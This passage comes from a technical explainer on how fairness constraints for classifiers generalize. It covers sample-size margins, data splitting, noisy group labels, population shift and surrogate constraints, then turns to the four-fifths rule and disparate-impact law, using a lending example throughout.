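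| People in each group | Margin on one rate | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 13.9 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 2,400 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 1.4 points |

The size of the smallest group limits how precisely the gap can be estimated. With 400 people in one group and 3,600 in the other, the margin on the gap is 5.2 points, and adding a million people to the larger group would only lower it to 4.9. Equal opportunity counts only the people who would repay. If 30% of a 400-person group would repay, the lender has 120 people from whom to estimate the group's true positive rate, with a margin of about 9 points.

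The lender can be confident that the true gap is within the tolerance only if the measured gap plus its margin of error is no larger than the tolerance. If the margin alone exceeds the tolerance, even a measured gap of zero isn't enough, so a lender with 400 people in each group can't verify a 5-point tolerance. Fairlearn's default limit allows a 2-point difference between two groups of equal size. Verifying that takes at least 4,800 people in each group if the rates are near one half.

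The gap on the training data is a worse guide to the true gap than these margins suggest. The most accurate classifier uses the whole tolerance, so its training gap is usually right at the limit. That alone would make the true gap about as likely to be above the limit as below it. Training also picks the classifier that best fits the people in the training data, and a flexible model can meet the limit on them by chance.

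The slightly looser limit that Agarwal and colleagues use in training protects accuracy because it keeps chance variation in the sample from ruling out the best classifier that meets the tolerance in the whole population. A lender that has to keep the gap among new applicants below 5 points should instead train with a smaller tolerance, such as 3 points, which will usually raise the error a little.

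### What a finite sample can guarantee

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, worked out how much data equalized odds requires. They explain that no sample can guarantee exact equality, because equal rates in a sample almost never mean equal rates in the population, and small groups often can't have equal rates at all, as in the earlier example with 7 and 10 reoffenders.

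They therefore aim for a tolerance $\alpha$ on the larger of the two gaps. They measure each gap within a cell, meaning the people who share a group and a true label, so that a lender can't neglect a rare cell. If the limit were instead 5% of all applicants, and the creditworthy members of one group made up only 0.5% of applicants, the lender could refuse all of those members and still pass.

Their test for discrimination flags a classifier if its gap in the sample exceeds $\alpha/2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the test clears a classifier that has no gap and flags one whose gap is at least $\alpha$, provided that

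$$n > \frac{16\ln(32/\delta)}{\alpha^2 P_{\min}},$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the rarest cell's share of the population. For a 5-point tolerance and $\delta = 0.05$, this means about 41,000 people in the rarest cell. If that cell is 5% of applicants, the lender needs about 830,000 records. The formula is conservative, since the usual normal approximation gives about 4,000 people per cell when rates are near one half. Both calculations imply that halving the tolerance takes four times as much data.

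Learning a fair classifier is harder than testing one, because the learner searches through many classifiers and may find one that only looks fair on the sample. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if the learner simply minimizes error under a constraint on the training data, the true gap can grow with the complexity of the model family. Their solution splits the data in half:

1. On the first half, find the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose measured gap is within a small tolerance.
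2. On the second half, adjust its decisions in each group, as in the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues.

The second step chooses only four numbers when there are two groups: the probability of approval for each combination of group and original decision. So few numbers leave little room to fit the sample by accident. The final gap is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n P_{\min}}},$$

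whatever the complexity of the model. Up to constant factors, keeping the gap within $\alpha$ takes no more data than detecting a gap of $\alpha$. The complexity of the model still affects how much data the lender needs for accuracy.

The first step has to account for fairness too. Suppose half of all applicants would repay, group membership predicts repayment correctly for 95% of people, and an independent feature does so for 90%. The most accurate rule approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other. The second step uses only the group and that rule's decision, which now carry the same information, so it can reach equalized odds only by giving everyone the same chance of approval, which makes half the decisions wrong. A rule based on the feature would have satisfied equalized odds with 10% errors. Giving the second step each person's estimated probability of repaying, instead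 of a yes-or-no decision, avoids this failure, but only if the model family is rich enough to estimate those probabilities well.

The two-step method needs few people but may need an enormous amount of computation, because minimizing the number of wrong decisions is intractable for almost any interesting model family. Woodworth and colleagues prove that an easier version is also hard. In that version, the loss is smoother than the error rate, and the learner must come within 1/8 of the loss of the best linear rule with exact equalized odds while keeping its own gap below 1/8. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, any method that always succeeds takes exponential time in the worst case. To prove this, they use a classification problem already known to be hard as one group's data and make the other group's data so simple that a fair rule must also solve the hard problem.

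A tolerance of 12 points therefore does not make the problem easy in general. This is a worst-case result, and similar results for ordinary classification rarely stop anyone from training a model. But the result does explain why the reductions method has to assume a good solver.

### Separate data for the constraint

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) extends data splitting to constraints other than equalized odds. In the game behind the reductions method, one player chooses the model and the other sets the multipliers. Cotter and colleagues give the first player a training set and the second a separate validation set. If the model meets the limit only by overfitting the training set, the gap on the validation set will exceed the limit and the second player will raise the multiplier.

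The algorithm chooses only the multipliers on the validation set, one per constraint plus one for accuracy. With $m$ constraints and $n$ validation examples, the difference between the true gap and the validation gap is therefore on the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the model is a large neural network. The theorems cover idealized versions of the algorithm, but the experiments used simpler versions that have no guarantee.

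Those experiments compared giving both players all the records with giving each player half of them. The table averages 100 runs of one of the algorithms. Each pair gives the error on new people, then how many points the worst constraint was over its limit. A negative second number means the model was below every limit.

| Data | No constraint | Shared data | Separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | 14.2%, 30.0 | 17.3%, 2.2 | 19.9%, −0.8 |
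| Business listings | 15.6%, 27.8 | 22.2%, 7.3 | 22.1%, 7.2 |
| Adult income | 15.6%, 7.5 | 15.6%, 1.1 | 16.9%, 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 35.3%, 4.6 | 35.3%, 3.8 | 37.8%, 0.4 |

The constraint failed to transfer most clearly on COMPAS. With shared data, the model met its limits on the training records with half a point to spare but exceeded them by 3.8 points on new people, hardly better than with no constraint. Cotter and colleagues chose this model, a neural network, because it overfits, and its error was 21.6% in training and 35.3% on new people. Separate data almost eliminated the violation but raised the error by 2.5 points.

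On the business listings, separate data made no difference. The model exceeded its limits by 4 points even on the validation set, and a second data set can't help a model that doesn't meet its constraints in the first place. In simulations, separate data helped most with the most complex models. A lender with a simple model and plenty of records may do better by keeping all its data together and training with a slightly smaller tolerance, though these experiments didn't test this.

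### Returning a model only if it passes a test

An average violation near zero still leaves many runs over the limit. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, instead limit the probability that training returns an unacceptable model. For a gap and a tolerance, their requirement is

$$P\big(\text{true gap of the returned model} \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

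where the probability is over the random draw of the training data. They call algorithms that meet it "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

Their algorithm also splits the data. It uses the first part to choose one candidate model that is accurate and likely to pass a later test. It then uses the second part to compute a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's gap. If the bound is within the tolerance, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Suppose the second part contains 400 people from each group and the measured gap is 2 points. With a margin of about 7 points, the upper bound would be about 9 points, so a lender with a 5-point tolerance would get no model.

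How much data the algorithm needs depends heavily on how it computes the bound. The strict version uses inequalities that hold for any bounded quantity. The approximate version uses tools such as Student's $t$-test, which assume that averages are close to normally distributed. For a rate measured on 400 people, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of 6.8 points, compared with 4.9 from the normal approximation. Thomas and colleagues compared the two versions on simulated job applicants. The strict version needed about 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time, and the approximate version needed about 10,000.

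They also predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, and the average errors for the two groups differed by about 0.27 grade points. With a tolerance of 0.05, the approximate algorithm reduced this difference to 0.03 or less, with slightly higher squared error. It returned a model every time, but each run left out only one student, so the runs were nearly identical and can't show how often the algorithm would fail on fresh data.

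A second experiment does test that. Thomas and colleagues drew 250 training sets at each of many sizes and predicted whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, using five fairness criteria. Both versions of their algorithm broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials, as guaranteed. Fairlearn often broke it when the training set was small, even under demographic parity, which it was designed for. One would expect this from a method that aims for the limit itself and has no test afterwards. The limits were loose: 15 points for demographic parity, 20 for equal opportunity and 35 for equalized odds. With tighter limits, both versions of their algorithm would have needed more data to return anything.

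The methods suit different lenders. Using separate data for the constraint always produces a model, and its gap is usually closer to the limit than with shared data. The test gives a known risk of failure but may produce no model, in which case the lender has to keep its current process, which may have a larger gap.

### Errors in the recorded group

All of these methods assume that the records list everyone's group correctly. Survey respondents may hide their group for fear of discrimination, and a company may alter some entries to protect privacy. Random errors in the recorded groups make the gap between groups look smaller than it is.

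Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, show by exactly how much. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the people recorded in group A really belong to B, and a share $\beta$ of those recorded in B really belong to A. If the errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions within each true group, the recorded groups' selection rates are

$$\tilde p_A = (1-\alpha)\,p_A + \alpha\, p_B, \qquad \tilde p_B = \beta\, p_A + (1-\beta)\,p_B.$$

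Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\tilde p_A - \tilde p_B = (1-\alpha-\beta)(p_A - p_B).$$

To keep the true gap within $\varepsilon$, the lender should therefore train with a tolerance of $(1-\alpha-\beta)\,\varepsilon$. If 15% of the people in each recorded group are misclassified, the factor is 0.7 and a 5-point tolerance becomes 3.5 points. A lender that ignored the errors and enforced 5 points could have a true gap of 7.1 points.

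The factor is much smaller when one group is rare. Suppose A is 90% of the population, and the records list the wrong group for 15% of the people in each true group. Of every 1,000 people, the records then list 135 members of A and 85 members of B as B. About 61% of recorded B is therefore wrong, compared with 2% of recorded A. The factor is 0.37, so keeping the true gap within 5 points requires a tolerance of 1.8 points on the recorded groups. Enforcing 5 points on the recorded groups would allow a true gap of almost 14.

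Errors also make the gap harder to measure. Dividing the measured gap by the factor $1-\alpha-\beta$ widens its margin of error, so the lender needs $1/(1-\alpha-\beta)^2$ times as many people in each recorded group for the same precision. That is about twice as many when the factor is 0.7 and seven times as many when it is 0.37.

Lamy and colleagues tested the correction on 7,918 COMPAS records after switching each person's recorded race with a probability of 15%. They used a modified version of the reductions method. The corrected tolerance kept the true gap close to the intended level and reduced accuracy only slightly. Ignoring the errors led to large violations, and trying to clean the records first reduced accuracy much more. In data on 3,738 law students, they recorded 20% of one group as the other and then gave the method wrong estimates of that share. The true gap stayed close to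 its level without errors as long as the estimate was reasonably accurate.

The correction depends on the errors being random, so the simple factor does not apply if people who expect a refusal are the most likely to hide their group. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) extends the theory to attributes with more than two values and to errors in the records of future applicants.

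### When the population changes

A model can pass every test at launch and exceed its tolerance a year later because the economy has changed, the lender has expanded into another region, or applicants have adapted to what the model rewards. How much the gap between groups moves depends on the fairness criterion and on what changed.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study changes in base rates. They assume that the share of people who would repay changes in each group, but that creditworthy people in a group have the same distribution of features as before, and so do future defaulters. True and false positive rates then stay the same, so any limit on equalized odds or equal opportunity carries over exactly. The selection rate doesn't, because it is a mixture of the two:

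$$\text{selection rate} = \pi \cdot TPR + (1-\pi)\cdot FPR,$$

where $\pi$ is the group's base rate. If $\pi$ changes, the selection rate changes by $TPR - FPR$ times as much.

In the example with 200 applicants, the best rule for a 10-point tolerance approves 40% of group A and 30% of group B. Its true positive rate is 60% in A and about 76% in B, and its false positive rate is 10% in A and about 11% in B. The table shows what happens if the lender keeps using this rule after base rates change.

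| Change in base rates | Selection rate in A | Selection rate in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| B falls by 10 points | 40% | 23.5% | 16.5 points |
| Both fall by 10 points | 35% | 23.5% | 11.5 points |
| A rises and B falls by 10 points | 45% | 23.5% | 21.5 points |

Even an equal fall in both groups' base rates breaks the limit, because the rule separates good and bad applicants better in B than in A. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can't satisfy exact demographic parity at two different sets of base rates unless the changes cancel. A tolerance could absorb a small change, but an accurate classifier has already used all of it. Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating the new base rates from applicants whose outcomes are unknown and then resetting each group's threshold.

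Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, give limits on how large the gap can become. If each group's base rate changes by at most $B_g$, and the other assumptions are the same, then for two groups

$$\text{new gap} \le \text{old gap} + \sum_g B_g\,|TPR_g - FPR_g|.$$

With changes of up to 10 points, the bound in the example is 21.5 points, which the last row of the table reaches. The bound is far too high when both groups move in the same direction. It is also higher for more accurate classifiers, because the difference between their true and false positive rates is larger.

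Their second bound applies when the mix of applicants changes within each group but applicants with the same features remain equally likely to repay. Let $p_g$ be a group's selection rate, and let $V_g$ be the variance of the factor by which each kind of applicant becomes more or less common. Then

$$\text{new gap} \le \text{old gap} + \sum_g \sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)\,V_g}.$$

If kinds of applicants typically become 10% more or less common, $V_g$ is 0.01. With selection rates of 40% and 30%, the bound then allows the gap to almost double, from 10 points to about 19.5.

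Chen, Raab and colleagues checked both bounds on 1.6 million US census survey records, using models that predict whether someone earns more than \$50,000 and comparing men with women. When they applied models from 2014 to people in the same state in 2018, the first bound overestimated the change in the gap but had the right order of magnitude. When they moved models between states, the second bound was useful only for some choices of thresholds. In both cases the assumptions held only approximately. The bounds also don't show how much the population might change, so someone has to decide that in advance.

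A change in the groups' shares of the population is easier to handle. If nothing else changes, the difference between two groups' selection rates stays the same. But a limit on each group's deviation from the overall rate, such as Fairlearn's, can be exceeded, because a group's deviation grows as its share of applicants shrinks. A shift in another attribute can also matter. For example, if the lender compares men with women, the difference between their selection rates can change when the applicants become younger.

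*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes Shifty, a method by Giguere and colleagues that adapts the test of Thomas and colleagues to this case. Shifty recalculates the upper bound for the new shares, which the lender must know exactly or within a range, and returns no model if the bound is too high. In experiments in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), it returned no model in up to 5 of 10 runs at some settings.

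A change in each group's share of the population can also distort estimates of how much accuracy a tolerance preserves. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) gives the example of a medical model whose training data are 10% minority patients, while the region that will use it is 30% minority. An unconstrained model trained on those data is accurate for the wrong population. Compared with that model, one trained under a fairness constraint may seem more accurate, or the constraint may seem to reduce accuracy more than it really does. The remedy is to reweight the training data to match the new population before measuring how much parity reduces accuracy.

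More data or a stable population doesn't help if the lender constrains the wrong quantity. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) studies systems that first predict each person's outcome and then choose the best decisions based on those predictions. Requiring parity in the predicted outcomes removed the disparity by every measure available at the time of the decision, but on real income data, about a third of the original disparity remained in the true outcomes. The paper proves that the error is systematic, so a larger sample wouldn't remove it.

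After launch, demographic parity is easier to monitor than equalized odds, because a lender can compare selection rates as soon as it has made enough decisions. Equalized odds still holds when base rates change, but it is much harder to recheck. The lender has to wait for loans to be repaid or to default, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

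## Whether easier substitute constraints keep the tolerance

A lender with accurate records and a stable population can still exceed its tolerance, because many training methods limit a substitute constraint, a formula that is easier to work with than the actual gap in decisions. The formula's value can be close to zero while that gap is large.

### Why training methods use substitutes

Gradient descent trains many models by calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would affect some quantity, then adjusting the parameters accordingly. A selection rate changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, as Cotter, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018).

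In *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, Olfat and Aswani (2017) tried to avoid substitute constraints by giving each person a yes-or-no variable and solving for all of them exactly. This was too slow except on very small data sets. The reductions method constrains the true rates, but it needs a solver that can minimize weighted mistakes.

Most substitutes replace the count with an average of some function $\phi$ of each person's score $s$, and limit the difference between the groups:

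$$\left|\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\in A}\phi(s_i)-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B}\phi(s_i)\right|\le\tau.$$

If $\phi$ jumped from 0 to 1 at the threshold, the left-hand side would be the true gap. The linear substitute uses the score itself, $\phi(s)=s$. Zafar and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as a limit on the covariance between group and score, and Donini and colleagues used a version for equal opportunity in 2018. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the groups' shares of the population and $\bar s_A$ and $\bar s_B$ their average scores, then

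$$\text{covariance} = w_A w_B\,(\bar s_A-\bar s_B).$$

A covariance limit of 0.01 therefore allows average scores to differ by 0.04 between groups of equal size and by 0.11 with a 90–10 split. The covariance also depends on the units of the score. Dividing every score by 10 changes no decision but divides the covariance by 10.

### An 80-point gap with zero covariance

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score above zero. In group A, 90 people score 0.1 and 10 score −0.9. In group B, 10 people score 0.9 and 90 score −0.1. Both groups have an average score of zero, so the linear constraint holds exactly, but the lender approves 90% of A and 10% of B.

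The table shows 100 times the difference between the groups under several substitutes, for comparison with the true gap of 80 points. Scaling by 10 or 50 means multiplying every score by that number before applying $\phi$.

| Substitute | $\phi(s)$ | Unscaled | Scaled by 10 | Scaled by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $s$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convex–concave | $\min(0,s)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-s})$ | 0.3 | 31.6 | 78.8 |
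| Hyperbolic tangent | $\tanh(\max(0,s))$ | 1.8 | 58.5 | 80.0 |

The convex–concave formula, also from Zafar and colleagues, fails completely here because the negative scores add up to −9 in both groups. Even the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, is almost useless without scaling because it is nearly straight for scores this close to zero.

Olfat and Aswani considered the linear constraint weak because it only equalizes average scores, so they added a limit on the difference between the groups' variances. That limit would not help in this example either, because the scores in B are a mirror image of those in A and both variances are 0.09.

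### Tests of the linear constraint

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that such failures also happen on real data. They identify two weaknesses of the linear constraint. First, adding the same number to every score doesn't affect the constraint, because both groups' averages change by the same amount. In the example, lowering every score by 0.5 turns an 80-point gap in A's favor into a 10-point gap in B's favor, and the linear constraint holds exactly both times.

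Second, a flexible model can meet the constraint by changing a few people's scores a lot. Raising the score of one approved person in B by 10 raises B's average by 0.1 without changing any decision. When Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible models on 1,000 people from the Adult income data, tightening the limit had no effect on the true gap unless they also forced the models to be simpler.

They then ran tests on six data sets, requiring exact demographic parity and leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs. The table gives average results for flexible models on people whose data was not used in training. Each pair shows the true gap in points, then the error rate. SearchFair is the researchers' method. The last column shows the error rate from giving everyone the same prediction.

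| Data | No constraint | Linear constraint (Zafar) | SearchFair | Same prediction for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 20, 15% | 17, 15% | 1, 17% | 48% |
| Adult income | 21, 18% | 20, 18% | 1, 24% | 24% |
| Dutch census | 16, 19% | 13, 20% | 2, 23% | 48% |
| COMPAS | 20, 32% | 12, 35% | 7, 40% | 46% |
| Communities and crime | 67, 14% | 45, 20% | 2, 32% | 34% |
| German credit | 5, 25% | 6, 25% | 5, 25% | 29% |

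The linear constraint did better with simple models on most of the data sets, but not on CelebA, where the task is to use labels for other attributes to predict whether a celebrity is smiling in a photo. With a simple model, the constraint cut the difference between men's and women's average scores from 0.51 to 0.02. By that substitute measure alone, the model would look almost perfectly fair, but the true gap fell only from 25 points to 21.

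### SearchFair

SearchFair also trains with a substitute, but it decides how heavily to weight it by measuring the true gap. It minimizes

$$\text{loss} + \lambda\cdot\text{substitute} + \beta\cdot\text{model complexity},$$

where the substitute is signed, so that a larger $\lambda$ pushes decisions further toward one group. The method starts with one value of $\lambda$ that favors A and another that favors B. It trains a model halfway between them, measures which group that model favors, and repeats the process on the half that must contain a gap of zero. The researchers used ten such steps. A lender with a tolerance could stop as soon as the measured gap was small enough.

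Lohaus and colleagues prove that this works when the true gap changes continuously with $\lambda$. This continuity requires a strongly convex training problem, one that curves upward everywhere and has a single best solution. Training a neural network generally doesn't meet this condition. The proof also assumes that almost nobody's score is exactly at the threshold. The earlier example with 200 loan applicants breaks this assumption, which is why its gap could jump past zero.

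The guarantee covers the gap, up to sampling error, but not accuracy. On the Adult data, SearchFair made as many errors as a model that predicts the same outcome for everyone. Exact parity alone may not explain this, since Agarwal and colleagues removed most of the disparity in the same data with little extra error. However, their models could use sex as an input.

### Substitutes with better shapes

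Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, responded by looking for substitutes that don't fail on flexible models. They show that the linear formula can also sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In their simulated data, a model trained with it had 74% accuracy with a 3-point gap. Adding one person with extreme features, whom the unconstrained model already classified correctly, cut the accuracy to 53% at the same gap. Extreme scores are fairly common in practice. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, found them for more than 5% of people in both the Adult and the COMPAS data, almost all on the positive side.

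The underlying problem is that the linear formula has no lower limit. Suppose that A is the favored group and that some yes-or-no feature is more common in A than in B. Training can make the penalty as negative as it likes by giving this feature an ever more negative weight. The errors this causes also grow, but more slowly once the penalty weight exceeds

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{share of all people with the feature and a positive label}}{\text{share of A with the feature} - \text{share of B with it}}.$$

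In the Adult data, the feature for working in protective services sets this limit at about 0.066. Above it, predictions for those workers become far too confident, but overall accuracy barely changes because they make up only about 4% of the data. A neural network can learn features that lower the limit further. On CelebA photos, the linear formula failed almost immediately.

One of the replacements that Bendekgey and Sudderth propose starts by rewriting the gap as A's selection rate plus B's refusal rate, minus one. It then replaces each count with a smooth function that is never below it:

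$$\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\in A}\log_2(1+e^{s_i})+\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B}\log_2(1+e^{-s_i})-1.$$

If this is at most 0.05, the lender's gap in favor of A is guaranteed to be at most 5 points. But the bound is very loose. For any score $s$, the two logarithms add up to at least 2, so the formula would give at least 100 points even if both groups had identical scores and so no gap. To get it down to 5 points, the model has to score B well above A. Lohaus and colleagues had found a similar problem with a 2019 method by Yongkai Wu, Lu Zhang and Xintao Wu, which combined an upper bound with a lower one. On simulated data, no classifier met both unless the limit on the gap was above 1.13, even though a gap can't exceed 1.

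Bendekgey and Sudderth therefore raise $\lambda$ instead of limiting the substitute. They measure the true gap after each training run and stop when it is within the tolerance. Their method is similar to SearchFair, but it aims for a tolerance instead of zero and doesn't require a convex problem. The bounded formulas were more stable than the linear one on images and text, but their predictions were somewhat worse. Training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find the best model at each $\lambda$.

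### Smooth steps and the effect of scaling

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, wanted a substitute accurate enough that a user could simply set a limit on it. Besides the sigmoid, they tested a smoothed step. This is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as the score goes from −0.5 to 0.5, with the corners rounded by replacing $\max(t,0)$ with

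$$\tfrac12\left(t+\sqrt{t^2+\mu}\right)$$

for a small $\mu$. They trained models on the Adult and law school data, requiring the lower selection rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the higher one, and compared that ratio with the one in the models' actual decisions.

| Substitute | Unscaled | Scaled by 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed step | Slightly short of the requested ratio | Close match |
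| Sigmoid | Far short of the requested ratio | Close match |
| Covariance | No direct way to request a ratio | Not applicable |

The unscaled sigmoid fails because its inputs cover too narrow a range. The models output a probability between 0 and 1. If the threshold is one half, a person's distance from it is at most 0.5, and the sigmoid of that distance is between 0.38 and 0.62. Even if a model selected every man and no woman, the ratio of the groups' averages would be at least 0.61, so requiring a ratio of at least 0.6 would not rule out any model.

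With a covariance limit, users have to find by trial and error which limit gives the ratio they want. Khatti and colleagues report constrained models that met requested ratios of 0.8 and 0.9 in their actual decisions, with accuracy of 81.4% and 80.8% on the Adult data. These figures are for the training data, but the researchers report similar results on new people. On a laptop, one training run on the Adult data took over six hours with the smoothed step and about two and a half with covariance.

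How closely a scaled substitute tracks the true gap depends on how many people are near the threshold. Suppose $\phi$ is within $\gamma$ of 1 for everyone selected and within $\gamma$ of 0 for everyone else. Each group's average is then within $\gamma$ of its selection rate, so if the substitute is at most $\varepsilon$,

$$\text{true gap} \le \varepsilon + 2\gamma.$$

Yao and colleagues state a limit of $\varepsilon/2+\gamma$, and Khatti and colleagues state $\varepsilon+\gamma$, but both are too low. For the example with the 80-point gap and the sigmoid scaled by 50, $\varepsilon$ is 0.788 and $\gamma$ is 0.0067. The published formulas give limits of 40.1 and 79.5 points, while the corrected one gives 80.1. The error matters little when $\gamma$ is this small, but a lender with many borderline applicants will have a larger $\gamma$. For $\gamma$ to be 0.01, everyone's score must be at least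 4.6 from the threshold with an unscaled sigmoid, or 0.09 with one scaled by 50.

Scaling also has a drawback. The closer $\phi$ is to a step, the flatter it is away from the threshold, which brings back the original problem with gradients. At a distance of 0.5, the slope of a sigmoid scaled by 50 is less than a billionth, so only people near the threshold influence how training closes the gap. Yao and colleagues warn against very large scales for this reason, and *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* recommends small constants for the hyperbolic tangent. Khatti and colleagues had no such difficulty at a scale of 50, but they tested only small networks, using a specialized optimizer.

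### Training on a substitute while measuring the true gap

Cotter and colleagues, whose later work on separate data for constraints appeared in the previous section, build the measurement into training. As in the reductions method, one player chooses the model and another sets the Lagrange multipliers. The first player needs gradients, but the second only needs to know how far each constraint is from its limit. So the model player minimizes

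$$\lambda_0\cdot\text{loss}+\sum_k\lambda_k\,\tilde g_k,$$

where $\tilde g_k$ is a smooth substitute for the violation of constraint $k$, while the other player maximizes $\sum_k\lambda_k\,g_k$, where $g_k$ is the true violation. The multipliers sum to one. If the substitute is satisfied but the true gap is still too large, the weight on that constraint keeps rising. If the substitute is too strict, the weight falls once the true gap is within its limit, so the lender doesn't lose accuracy by overcorrecting.

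The theory guarantees a randomized classifier that is nearly optimal and nearly meets the true constraints on average. This classifier combines at most one more model than there are constraints. The guarantee assumes a better optimizer than the gradient descent used in practice, and the paper gives no guarantee for a single deterministic model.

Lohaus and colleagues included a version of this method in their comparison. With flexible models, it left gaps of 1 to 6 points across the six data sets, while the linear constraint left gaps of 6 to 45. Its errors were close to SearchFair's, including on the Adult data, where it also did no better than a constant prediction. The two methods use different substitutes and training procedures, but both adjust the penalty according to the true gap, which is probably why they control that gap much better than the linear constraint does.

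### Checking the gap before reporting it

Users can't assume that a fairness method limits the true gap. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* that no standard method exists for training neural networks under constraints. Convex substitutes also remain in use. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) applies two to the COMPAS data because the original constraints are nonconvex.

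Before reporting that a model meets a 5-point tolerance, a lender should therefore turn the scores into decisions with the threshold it will use for real applicants, and compare the groups' rates directly. If it later changes the threshold, it has to measure the gap again. As advised earlier, it should also test on new people, allow for the margin of error and compare the model's accuracy with that of a constant prediction.

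Even a poor substitute can work if the true gap is measured and used to choose the training settings. When Lohaus and colleagues considered only settings whose measured gap was below 5 points, the linear constraint usually gave fair models too, though it still failed on CelebA with simple models. They object that this leaves it unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings made the model fair. That matters for comparing methods, but a lender mainly needs the final gap to be small. A lender that picks the best of many models this way should test that model on another set of people, because its measured gap may have been small partly by luck.

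## How the size of the tolerance is chosen

A lender that can measure its gap reliably still has to decide how large a gap to allow. Researchers have no common standard, and the experiments described so far used limits from 0.01 to 35 percentage points. The best-known threshold comes from US employment law.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain how employers should check tests and other hiring procedures for discrimination. A selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate "will generally be regarded" as evidence of adverse impact. The rule covers employment, but the same ratio can be calculated for loan approvals.

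At a 10-point tolerance, the lender in the example with 200 applicants approves 40% of group A and 30% of group B. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.75, so an employer with these selection rates would fail the four-fifths rule.

The four-fifths rule allows a gap between groups' selection rates of up to a fifth of the highest rate. That is 16 points if the highest rate is 80%, but only 2 points if it is 10%. A 10-point gap is allowed only when the highest rate is at least 50%.

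The agencies meant the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for finding serious disparities, not as a legal definition of discrimination. An employer that fails it can keep its procedure by validating it, which means showing evidence that the procedure measures or predicts job performance. A designer who adopts the rule's ratio of 0.8 as a training constraint is applying a stricter standard, because the constraint excludes every classifier with a lower ratio, however well it predicts.

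### Significance tests

Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the sample is small and the difference isn't statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 may also count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

A common test divides the gap by its standard error. With $n$ applicants in each of two groups and an overall selection rate of $p$,

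$$z = \frac{\text{gap}}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}},$$

and a value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Ratio | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% and 30% | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 40% and 30% | 0.75 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 40% and 38% | 0.95 | 2.9 |

The employer in the first row fails the four-fifths rule, but the difference in selection rates could easily be due to chance. If both groups had a true selection rate of 35%, samples of this size would give a ratio below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. The employer in the last row passes, although its 2-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

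The two tests can also agree on a fairly small sample. In 1982, 8 of 32 minority candidates (25%) passed New York's exam for prison captains, compared with 50% of the other 243 candidates. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.5, and $z$ was about 2.7.

A significance test can't set a tolerance, because any gap above zero becomes significant with enough applicants. It only helps show whether a measured gap is more than chance.

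### The rule's legal status in late 2026

The Guidelines interpret Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court decided that the ban covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, neither of which was significantly related to doing the job well. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. A case now has three steps:

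1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that serves its purpose with less disparate impact.

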